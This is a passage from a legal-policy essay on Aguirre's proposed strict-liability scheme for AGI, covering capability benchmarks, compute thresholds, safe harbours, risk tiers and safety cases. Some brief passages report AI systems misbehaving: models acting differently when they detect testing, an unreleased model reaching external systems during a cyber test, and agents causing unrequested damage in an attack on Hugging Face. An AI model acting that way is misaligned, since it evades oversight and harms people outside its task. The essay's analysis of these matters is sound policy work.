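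| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks. ChatGPT reached the competent level in short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated it as emerging overall because it was worse at most other tasks, including mathematics.

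The grid makes "expert" much more precise. Aguirre could adopt its threshold, the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which would give lawyers a defined standard to argue over. But a court could not have used the grid to classify a model, because Morris and colleagues proposed no set of tasks to go with it. They also did not specify what share of the tasks a general system must pass, saying only that it would probably be very high but below 100%.

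They say that to rule out AGI, it is enough to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If a statute adopted that rule, a company could search for a handful of odd failures and present them at trial in its defense, even if they had nothing to do with the accident.

The grid also treats generality crudely, with only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects to treating generality as all or nothing. It proposes five levels, based on how many different tasks an agent masters. Five levels would describe the hospital system better, but legislators would still have to choose the level at which strict liability begins.

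### Scoring a model by cognitive domain

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human mental tests. They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and split each domain into smaller abilities with sample tasks. To test working memory, for instance, an examiner might give the model a list of numbers, then ask it to add a number to the list and reverse the order.

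| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show how uneven a model's abilities can be, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often hide such gaps. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge file of notes every time. This partly works, but it takes a lot of computing and fails when the work lasts for weeks.

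This method comes closer to measuring generality than the other attempts described here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength that psychologists fixed the ten domains beforehand, so nobody can pass by picking a favourable subset. But the paper points out that covering many domains is not the same as coping with new conditions. A high total would therefore be stronger evidence that a system has a wide scope than that it could handle a task unlike any it had seen.

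The total is a poor legal threshold because it depends heavily on how the scores are combined. GPT-5 would get 64% if an expert witness counted mathematics twice and left out speed, but 47% if the witness counted long-term memory storage twice and left out mathematics. Another paper, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), objects to using a simple average because excellence in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 zero because it has a zero in one domain.

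Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and that different people might grade the same model differently, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. A court could use the profile, without the total, as evidence of which abilities a system had when it caused harm.

The scores also cannot show whether a model is strongly intelligent in Aguirre's sense. They are measured against a well-educated adult, and the mathematics tasks stop at calculus, so a professional mathematician and a good student could both get full marks.

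In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris, published a more careful procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and their list partly differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Testers would give an AI system unpublished tasks for each faculty, and outside auditors would check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's score in each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. This would provide good evidence, with a margin of error and a human comparison. But the score profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical, and they say that several faculties, including learning, still lack good tests.

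They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. The same model then seems more intelligent when it runs in better software. This drawback matters less for liability, since the model and its tools cause the harm together. But a problem arises when one company makes the model and another adds the tools that bring it up to expert level. Aguirre's autonomy test covers what a system "can easily be made to perform", but his intelligence test has no such wording, so the maker of the model could argue that the model it sold was below expert level.

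### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by combining their results on dozens of tests. The statistics resemble METR's time horizon, with the difficulty of a test in place of the length of a task. If a model has capability C and a test has difficulty D, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

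Epoch's index gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, OpenAI's o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 167. The units are arbitrary. The scores show that Astra is well ahead of GPT-5, but not whether either is as good as a human expert, because the index does not score humans. They also cannot show breadth, since a model could get the same score by being good at everything or by being brilliant at a few things.

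A legislature could still use Epoch's scores to compare models. Aguirre says that o3 is strongly intelligent and GPT-4 is not, so a statute could name o3 as the reference and treat any general model with an equal or higher score as strongly intelligent. The statute would not have to define an expert, and Epoch could add harder tests as models mastered the old ones. Models that score close to o3 would be hard to classify because Epoch's estimates change slightly as it adds data. For example, it gave o1 a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

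European officials have considered something similar. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged partly by "indicators and benchmarks". A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes to identify such capabilities by combining the results of many existing tests into a simple overall measure. That would suit a regulator looking for the most advanced models, but a claimant needs to know whether a particular model reached a fixed level.

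### The European Commission's test of generality

The AI Act already attaches legal duties to generality. They apply to models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition is close to the first part of Aguirre's test and is equally vague.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rule of thumb to identify general-purpose models, because the Commission concluded that it could not precisely list the tasks such a model must perform. A model is presumably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

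A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets the rule of thumb but is not general-purpose, because it does one thing. A smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. Classification therefore depends on "significant generality", and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the guidelines for not defining that term.

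The Commission and Aguirre disagree about two of his examples. He says that MuZero is general and image generators are not. The Commission excludes models that only play games but says that text-to-image models may qualify, because they can produce such a wide variety of pictures. This seems to stretch the word "general", since drawing a cat and drawing a bridge are hardly distinct tasks in the way that drawing and translating are. But the disagreement shows that careful people can apply similar words to the same system and reach opposite answers, and judges presumably would too.

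A claimant could not simply rely on the European test, because the guidelines do not bind developers and state that they do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". The test's threshold is also low, which is suitable for requiring developers to write documentation and publish a summary of the training data, but a strict liability statute would need to cover a narrower class of AI systems.

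The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests how it could do so. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a paper on the same proposal, explains that testers would measure a model in four cognitive domains and combine the results into one measure of generality. This measure would raise the same questions about weights and averages as the total that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

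### Whose expertise sets the bar

Aguirre rejects the phrase "human-level AI" because people differ enormously in any given skill, and because an AI system will be far above people in some skills and below them in others. Both objections also apply, a little less strongly, to "expert level". A high-school chess coach and the world champion are both experts compared with most people. Aguirre does not settle on one level of expertise, describing full AGI as working at the level of a "top human expert" in his main text but only as "human expert-level" in Appendix D.

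The measurements compare AI with yet other groups of people. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and Hendrycks and colleagues a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, but they do not apply this standard consistently. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it drew better pictures than "most people" could. It might have rated much lower against professional illustrators.

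The evidence is better in some fields. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, human experts average 70%. Aguirre reports that GPT-4o scored 56%, o1 78% and o3 88%. A court could reasonably conclude that o3 answers such questions better than an average expert, but not that it is as good a scientist, because scientists do more than answer set questions.

Medical malpractice law already offers a workable baseline, since courts compare a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague rather than the best surgeon in the country. A statute could similarly define expert level as doing as well as an ordinary qualified practitioner. It would also have to specify which tools the practitioner may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open for their own tests, but suggest that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. By the same reasoning, a programmer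 could use an AI assistant. But if the programmer may use the same model that is being tested, the model can hardly ever do better than the programmer, so it would not reach expert level however much it improved.

### How quickly an expert test wears out

Even a well-chosen test may become too easy to be useful in less time than a lawsuit takes. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of problems that would take excellent mathematicians a long time to solve. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

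The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch changed the problem set between the two measurements. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The improvement is far too large for these corrections to explain. But if a statute had defined expert mathematical ability by a score on the original problems, a developer close to the threshold could have challenged the answer key, and quite possibly won.

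A saturated test can still show that a model is above a liability rule's fixed threshold, even though it can no longer show which of two new models is better. The greater danger is that once a test has legal weight, developers will train on it or on very similar problems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that evaluators rephrase the questions or write similar ones, and a court-appointed expert could do the same.

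Excelling at mathematics also does not make a model expert at everything. A developer could argue that its model is not expert across a broad range by pointing to the uneven results of OpenAI's research agents, or to the model-designed evaluations that METR's staff could not use. The claimant could cite the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science in response.

The claimant would have the better argument if the court follows Aguirre's own examples. He counted o3 as strongly intelligent in March 2025 based on its performance in a few technical fields, and he counted GPT-4 as general. By those standards, the leading language models of late 2026 are both general and strongly intelligent. To avoid strict liability, a developer would have to dispute that its system is highly autonomous or qualify for a safe harbour.

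## How the scheme sorts systems: safe harbours and risk tiers

Aguirre uses autonomy, generality and intelligence to sort AI systems in two ways, one for liability and one for regulation. A developer whose system causes harm is strictly liable unless a "safe harbour" limits its liability to carelessness. The regulations sort systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, which determine what a developer must do before training or releasing a system.

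The scheme can treat the same system very differently for liability and for release. An oracle, which only answers questions, would carry ordinary liability, but its developer would need independent audits and government approval to release it.

### The five safe harbours

Appendix C of Keep the Future Human gives a developer five ways to return to fault-based liability, any one of which is enough. The system can be small, meaning the developer trains and runs it with little compute. It can be weak, narrow or passive, which roughly means it lacks intelligence, generality or autonomy. Or the developer can guarantee it is safe, secure and controllable.

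A developer can qualify for the low-compute harbour just by supplying credible estimates of the system's training compute and top running speed. The other four harbours require the developer to write a safety case and get an agency or a credentialed auditor to approve it.

A large system that is strong in all three traits could use only the guarantee. Its developer would have to prove mathematically that the system is safe, or produce a risk analysis showing "a negligible level of expected harm". Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, for instance that a person can shut the program down. Aguirre hopes that AI will help to extend such proofs to AI systems themselves, but he admits this is very ambitious. For now, developers would therefore have to rely on risk analysis.

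Expected harm is the probability of each possible accident multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all accidents. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case that tolerates a yearly chance of just under one in ten million of an event killing at least 1,000 people. If such an event killed exactly 1,000, the expected harm at that limit would be 0.0001 deaths a year, which most people would call negligible. If it killed everyone on Earth, the same probability would mean about 800 expected deaths a year. A developer therefore can't qualify for this safe harbour just by showing that a disaster is very unlikely. Buhl and colleagues also wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, so developers may be unable to qualify in practice.

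It is unclear what happens to a developer that never claims a harbour. Strict liability covers only systems with all three traits, so the maker of a passive system should not need a harbour. But Aguirre also wants developers of powerful models to bear the burden of showing that those models are safe enough. He leaves groups of companies, working with nonprofits and government agencies, to develop standards for how courts should treat unclaimed harbours. A university that publishes a small protein model should not become strictly liable because it forgot to file paperwork. One solution would be to make the developer prove that a trait is missing if its system exceeds the compute limit, and otherwise make whoever sues prove that the system has all three.

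### The five risk tiers

Appendix D sets the regulatory duties:

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three traits | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one trait | nothing | depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | strong in two traits | register with the national authority | approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorized level; independent audits |
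| RT-3 | strong in all three traits | get approval for a safety and security plan | safety case that guarantees this limit on risk; cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values, robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | any model above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | prohibited | prohibited |

The RT-4 ban would last until countries agreed to lift the cap. At RT-2, auditors would attack the system both from outside and with access to its internals. Authorities in every country where people can use the model would have to approve the results, which could mean most of the world for an online service.

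The duties before training are hard to apply because a developer can't measure a system's traits until it has trained the system. A company might register a run as RT-2 and end up with a model that is strong in all three traits, because training can produce abilities nobody planned. It would then have trained an RT-3 system without approval. Aguirre warns against building systems first and judging their safety later, because there will be enormous pressure to use them and somebody may steal them. Regulators could reduce the problem by treating all very large training runs of general models as RT-3 until tests showed otherwise.

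### How regulation would replace the safe harbours

Aguirre expects that once regulators are ready, complying with regulation "can become the safe harbor", and the harbours for weak, narrow and passive systems would turn into lighter regulatory requirements. The oracle's developer, for example, would at first reduce its liability by showing that the oracle is passive. A few years later, the developer would register a new version as RT-2, pass the audits, and keep the lower liability by complying with the rules. California's SB 813 would have offered developers a similar bargain.

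A company could not lawfully release an AGI system in RT-3 without approval, and approval would return the company to fault-based liability. Strict liability would then apply mostly to companies that broke the rules. The safety standard would also be lower, because the original harbour requires negligible expected harm, while RT-3 only requires the risk to stay below whatever level the authorities permit. If an approved system caused an accident within that permitted risk, victims would get no compensation unless they could prove carelessness. It would be better to keep RT-3 systems under strict liability even after approval.

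Formal compliance can also hide danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the way Japan governed the industry encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious safety problems persisted despite formal procedures. An AI developer with a safe harbour would be tempted to do the same, because it could lose its protection if its engineers recorded that a supposedly passive model could work alone for days.

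### Compute and the range where strict liability applies

Aguirre wants the limit for the low-compute harbour to be at most a tenth of the caps, though he does not set an exact figure. That means no more than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for operation. Strict liability would therefore apply mainly to systems trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

The compute range for strict liability has exceptions at both ends. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would lose the safe harbour if it ran faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, about the speed of 10,000 H100 chips by Aguirre's conversion. Aguirre also wants the liability statute early, so it might take effect before the compute caps, in which case strict liability would have no upper compute limit until the caps followed.

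The speed limit also needs a clearer definition. Under Aguirre's main counting rule, one customer's use of a model would not normally count towards another's. But he approximates this with the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model, which would include every customer's use, so a small chatbot could lose its safe harbour just by becoming popular.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, its 2025 model, which is within the range, and that the training cost $490 million. At the same cost per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $98 million and 10^27 about $980 million. The safe harbour could therefore cover almost any system that cost less than $100 million to train.

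Epoch warns that its Grok 4 figures depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Outside estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 are speculative, but one is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above the cap. According to Epoch, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have doubled and reached the cap about five months after Grok 4. Some developers may well have passed the cap without disclosing it.

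Some older models are also hard to classify. Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of the harbour's limit. A developer knows its own figures, but a victim who doubted them would have little evidence to check them against. Epoch sometimes infers training compute from a model's test scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

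Even perfect compute figures would only measure size. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 may qualify as small, depending on how much compute OpenAI used in later stages of training, while an older and less capable model could exceed the limit. Compute is an even worse guide to specialized systems. AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, and Epoch searched in 2025 for biology and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

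Kierans and colleagues explain that EU law presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can consider how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and how many businesses use it. Aguirre's safe harbour should include a similar override, which it now lacks.

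OpenAI would go further and base regulation on capability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules. Such rules would address the danger more directly, but they would bring back the measurement problems that make compute attractive.

### Eight systems classified

The table applies both parts of the scheme to eight systems, taking Aguirre's own examples as the starting point.

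| System | Strong traits | Tier | Liability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | intelligence | RT-1 | fault-based | expert at predicting protein shapes, but narrow, passive and small |
| Self-driving car | autonomy; intelligence (disputed) | RT-1 or RT-2 (disputed) | fault-based | narrow; intelligent only if it drives as well as an expert driver |
| GPT-4 | generality; autonomy (disputed) | RT-1 or RT-2 (disputed) | fault-based | weak, and small at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP; wrappers could make it act |
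| MuZero | intelligence; generality (disputed) | RT-1 or RT-2 (disputed) | fault-based | small; the method is general, but each trained network is narrow |
| o3 | generality and intelligence; autonomy (disputed) | RT-2 or RT-3 (disputed) | disputed | can use tools; Epoch gives no compute figure |
| Chat-only frontier model | generality and intelligence; autonomy (disputed) | RT-2 or RT-3 (disputed) | disputed | only answers, but a customer can connect it to tools |
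| Frontier agent of late 2026 | all three | RT-3, or RT-4 if above a cap | strict, unless small or guaranteed safe | plans and acts with little supervision; compute uncertain |
| Narrow expert virology model | intelligence | RT-1, but Aguirre would move it up | fault-based | narrow and passive, but it could help someone make a dangerous virus |

Most of the disputes affect only a system's risk tier, because one safe harbour is enough to avoid strict liability. Whether MuZero is general, for example, does not change what a victim would have to prove. The tier still matters to developers, because RT-2 requires registration and audits, while RT-1 may require nothing.

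For o3 and the chat-only model, liability depends on autonomy. If their developers can show that the models remain passive after modest modification, liability is fault-based. If not, the models are probably in the triple intersection, and only low compute or a safety guarantee would help. The late-2026 agent is easier to classify. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test, and a developer would struggle to call that model passive.

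The scheme has a more serious gap in how it treats the virology model. Aguirre writes that such a system should "probably go in a higher tier" even if it is narrow and passive, but he is discussing regulatory scrutiny. Nothing in Appendix C raises its liability, and its developer could probably claim the narrow, passive and low-compute harbours. If a terrorist used the model to make a virus, victims would have to prove that the developer was careless. This seems odd, since Aguirre himself notes that the law already imposes strict liability on people who transport infectious agents. The three traits help identify systems that might escape human control, but a model can also be dangerous because it does exactly what its user asks. Legislators could fix this by denying those harbours to models with expert skill in a short list of dangerous fields.

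### Who writes and checks a safety case

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a company board or a regulator uses it to make a decision. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The safety case contains the developer's claim, the argument and evidence for it, and the conditions under which all this holds. For the oracle, the claim might be that it can't act without a person. The evidence might be tests with many kinds of software, and the conditions might include a ban on retraining.

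Safety cases come from older industries. British nuclear regulation introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread after a series of accidents led people to doubt that fixed design rules made companies look hard enough for dangers. They suit AI in one respect, because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do and can choose the appropriate evidence. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that bad ones may sometimes pass because reviewers have to rely on judgment.

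Reviewers also need access to the same information as the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving private auditors deep and secure access to non-public information, so that companies do not assess themselves. Aguirre requires auditors to be credentialed by an agency but does not specify who would choose or pay them. If developers did both, auditors might lose clients by being strict. Aguirre would also have groups of companies help write the definitions of the harbours and the standards for granting them. Their technical knowledge would be useful, but they would be helping to draft exceptions to their own liability, so a public agency should make the final decisions.

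Most of Aguirre's safe harbours also require a different document from the safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe, which must show that the outcome is safe enough, not just that the product has certain features. A developer can qualify for a harbour by showing that its system is narrow, whether or not it is safe, as the virology model illustrates. Approval would be more meaningful if the developer also had to address the obvious ways the system could cause major harm.

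Feakins and colleagues, who include safety engineers and a lawyer, complain more broadly that developers make safety cases for AI by testing a finished system, finding no problem and arguing that it is therefore safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want developers to start the safety case at the design stage and update it until they retire the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

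### Why it is harder to show that a trait is absent

One successful test can show that a system has a capability. For example, an agent that books a flight, hires a contractor and pays the bill without help has shown that it can take complex actions alone. Showing that a system is passive or weak is harder, because the developer has to rule out success under every reasonable set of conditions and can test only some of them.

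If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to complete a harmful task and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that all 300 attempts fail, and customers who make 10,000 attempts will succeed about ten times. More tests would give a better estimate, but only for the software, instructions and tools tested.

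A customer may find better ways to use a model than its testers did. Testers might give the model a browser and a calculator, while a customer connects it to a program that divides work among 50 copies and checks their answers. Later training on a few thousand well-chosen examples may also bring out an ability that the model never displayed in testing. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Repeating the same test would then make the result look more certain than it is.

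*Safety Cases* (2024) describes what a developer would need for an "inability argument", which claims that a system is too weak to be dangerous. The developer first asks a team of attackers to find ways in which the system or its users could do unacceptable harm. The team then designs "proxy tasks", which are simpler tasks that any system able to do such harm could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them, and it must keep failing them as people modify it while it is in use. The developer also has to show that the training would have revealed the ability if it existed, and that the attackers were about as inventive as real users.

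Each step can fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the method to hacking, requires the developer to explain why the proxy tasks are good indicators of real skill and why the tests are sufficient evidence. A model that fails an artificial hacking puzzle might still break into a poorly protected company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a newer safety case and lists objections to it, including that two of its claims depend on the same kind of proxy test. Many of the objections would defeat an argument based only on the model's inability. They weaken this safety case less because it relies mostly on controls and other safeguards, and the paper finds strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether.

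This is a problem for Aguirre, because the weak and passive harbours depend only on what a system is unable to do. A developer with excellent controls would have to use the guarantee, which has a much higher standard. He also says that people assessing risk should assume that users will remove any removable guardrails from widely available models, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very good. These assumptions are sensible, but they make it even harder for a capable general model to qualify for the passive harbour. That harbour will probably be most useful to makers of systems that are clearly not agents.

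### Split products and composite systems

A company could try to avoid strict liability by selling a dangerous system in pieces. One subsidiary might sell a highly intelligent general model that only answers questions, claiming it is passive, while another sells simple software that turns those answers into actions, claiming it is weak. A customer who buys both has a system with all three traits. Aguirre partly anticipates this by requiring a passive system to remain passive after modest modification, but a court should also judge the pieces together whenever their makers designed or advertised them for joint use.

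Splitting a system might work better against the safe harbour's compute limit. Aguirre's cap applies to all the computation behind an output, including every neural network that contributed to it. His safe harbour refers to "total Training Compute", but he defines training compute for a single network. A developer could therefore train two networks with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each and run them together. Each would be below the harbour's limit, although the total is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The statute should use the combined system's total for both the cap and the safe harbour.

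The counting rules have another loophole. Aguirre traces computation back through any AI-written training data, but stops where a person "has provided a significant change to the input". A company might pay people to edit a large model's answers, train a smaller model on the edited text and leave the large model's compute out of the smaller model's total. The rule needs a strict definition of a significant change, because otherwise companies could cheaply exclude a lot of compute through light editing.

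A developer could also concentrate its compute on one skill. Aguirre predicts that companies with limited compute might use about half for general training and the rest for a narrow range of tasks, and get superhuman ability in that range. Half of 10^26 FLOP would be more than twice what OpenAI used for GPT-4. If the company used the other half to train for hacking, it could build a system with superhuman hacking ability and broad general knowledge that still qualified for the low-compute harbour. Aguirre presents such systems as a benefit of the caps. They might be in medicine, but the harbour doesn't distinguish between medicine and hacking.

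Composite systems are harder to judge because Aguirre wants companies to build them. None of the parts would be close to AGI, but the whole system would be very general and capable. He concedes that components could communicate more efficiently in ways people can't understand, but says human understanding should take priority.

A system built from several components should count as one system, since its combined abilities are what customers pay for and what could hurt people. If a person has to be involved in each important decision, it would be RT-2 and could qualify as passive. If the operator can remove that step and let the components direct one another, it is RT-3, however modest each component looks. Readable messages between the components would help investigators after an accident, but they provide oversight only if somebody reads them in time to act.

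### Harbours granted in error and thresholds that go out of date

Suppose an agency approves a developer's claim in January that its model is passive. In June a hobbyist publishes software that lets the model work alone for days, and in August a customer's copy running this software damages a hospital's computers. Appendix C does not cover whether the safe harbour still applies. If approval is final, the hospital has to prove negligence even if the approval was a mistake or is now out of date. If any court can overturn approval after an accident, developers can't rely on it and have less reason to apply.

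A compromise would protect developers that disclosed everything they knew, but only while the harbour's assumptions remain true. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch works this way. It leaves a margin for a year of improvements in the surrounding software and for extra training above a tenth of the original pretraining compute, and the developer must prepare a new case once either margin runs out. In the example, the harbour would have covered the hobbyist's software only if the developer had left enough margin for it. A developer that hid test results should not qualify for the harbour at all.

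Even if the safe harbour were valid, the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent. If the safety case mentioned the danger and the developer did nothing about it, the document would be valuable evidence for the hospital, provided the statute gave victims access to it.

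Fixed compute limits will also go out of date. As companies spend more, ordinary models will exceed the limit and lose the safe harbour. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, the efficiency gains that could erode Aguirre's caps will let more dangerous models stay under the limit. Raising the limit to spare ordinary models would exempt more dangerous ones as well.

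Regulators would have to revise the limit often. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A legislature that reconsidered its numbers every two years would be too slow. An agency could revise them faster, but it would also need the power to withdraw the low-compute safe harbour from a particular model as soon as tests showed that the model was dangerous.

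## Is building such a system an abnormally dangerous activity?

Aguirre would ask legislators to classify building AGI as abnormally dangerous, but American judges can also add an activity to this category without a statute. Some legal scholars think that advanced AI belongs there. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance and tort law, likens developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

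Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, disagrees with Aguirre in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He thinks negligence, with some changes, should remain the main rule for companies that develop general-purpose models. He also thinks governments urgently need to regulate these companies before harm occurs, so he and Aguirre disagree less about the danger than about what courts should do.

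### The case for strict liability

The case rests on five premises:

1. A serious risk remains even when a developer takes reasonable care.
2. The activity is uncommon.
3. Victims cannot prove carelessness inside a laboratory whose workings they cannot see.
4. Negligence law deals with how carefully a company builds a system, and cannot reach its decision to build one at all.
5. A company that bears the full cost of a dangerous activity will choose the right amount of it.

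Residual danger does not by itself make an activity abnormally dangerous in law, though supporters of strict liability sometimes write as if it did. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, points out that railways carry liquefied chlorine, which can escape and form lethal clouds, yet courts still generally judge them by negligence. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of its model bill, therefore overstates the case when it calls an AI model helping someone develop a bioweapon "exactly the kind of risk the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous". Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

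The evidence of danger is still considerable, and some of it comes from the developers. Ramakrishnan reports that in June 2026 OpenAI found that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The attack on Hugging Face a month later showed that AI agents can also do damage nobody asked for. But the attack does not show that the risk remains after reasonable care. If OpenAI contained its agents badly, Hugging Face could win a negligence claim, and the attack would be a reason to enforce existing law.

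Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, explains that negligence is a weaker deterrent when outsiders struggle to find out how careful someone was. A blasting company can take many precautions, such as training its workers, studying the rock, placing the explosive carefully and warning the neighbours. A court can check only some of these, so under a negligence rule the company has little legal reason to take the others. Under strict liability, it would spend $1,000 on a safety barrier that prevented $5,000 of expected harm, even if no judge would have thought of barriers. Causation aside, the court would only need to know how much harm the blast had done. AI developers also make many choices that outsiders rarely see, such as how long to keep testing and which staff warnings to act on.

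Liability rules also affect how much of an activity people do. Suppose a car trip costs the driver $50 in precautions and creates $70 of expected harm to pedestrians. The trip is worthwhile for society only if the driver gains more than $120 from it. Under negligence, a careful driver does not pay for accidents, so he goes whenever the trip is worth more than $50 to him. Under strict liability, he also bears the $70, so he goes only when the trip is worth more than $120 to him.

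An AI company might similarly expect to earn $300 million from an agent that, despite every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $40 billion of damage. The expected harm is $400 million, so the company would not release the agent under strict liability, though it would under negligence. This assumes that the company could pay $40 billion, which few could. It also assumes that the company's earnings reflect the agent's full value to society, and Ramakrishnan bases his main objection on the many cases where they do not.

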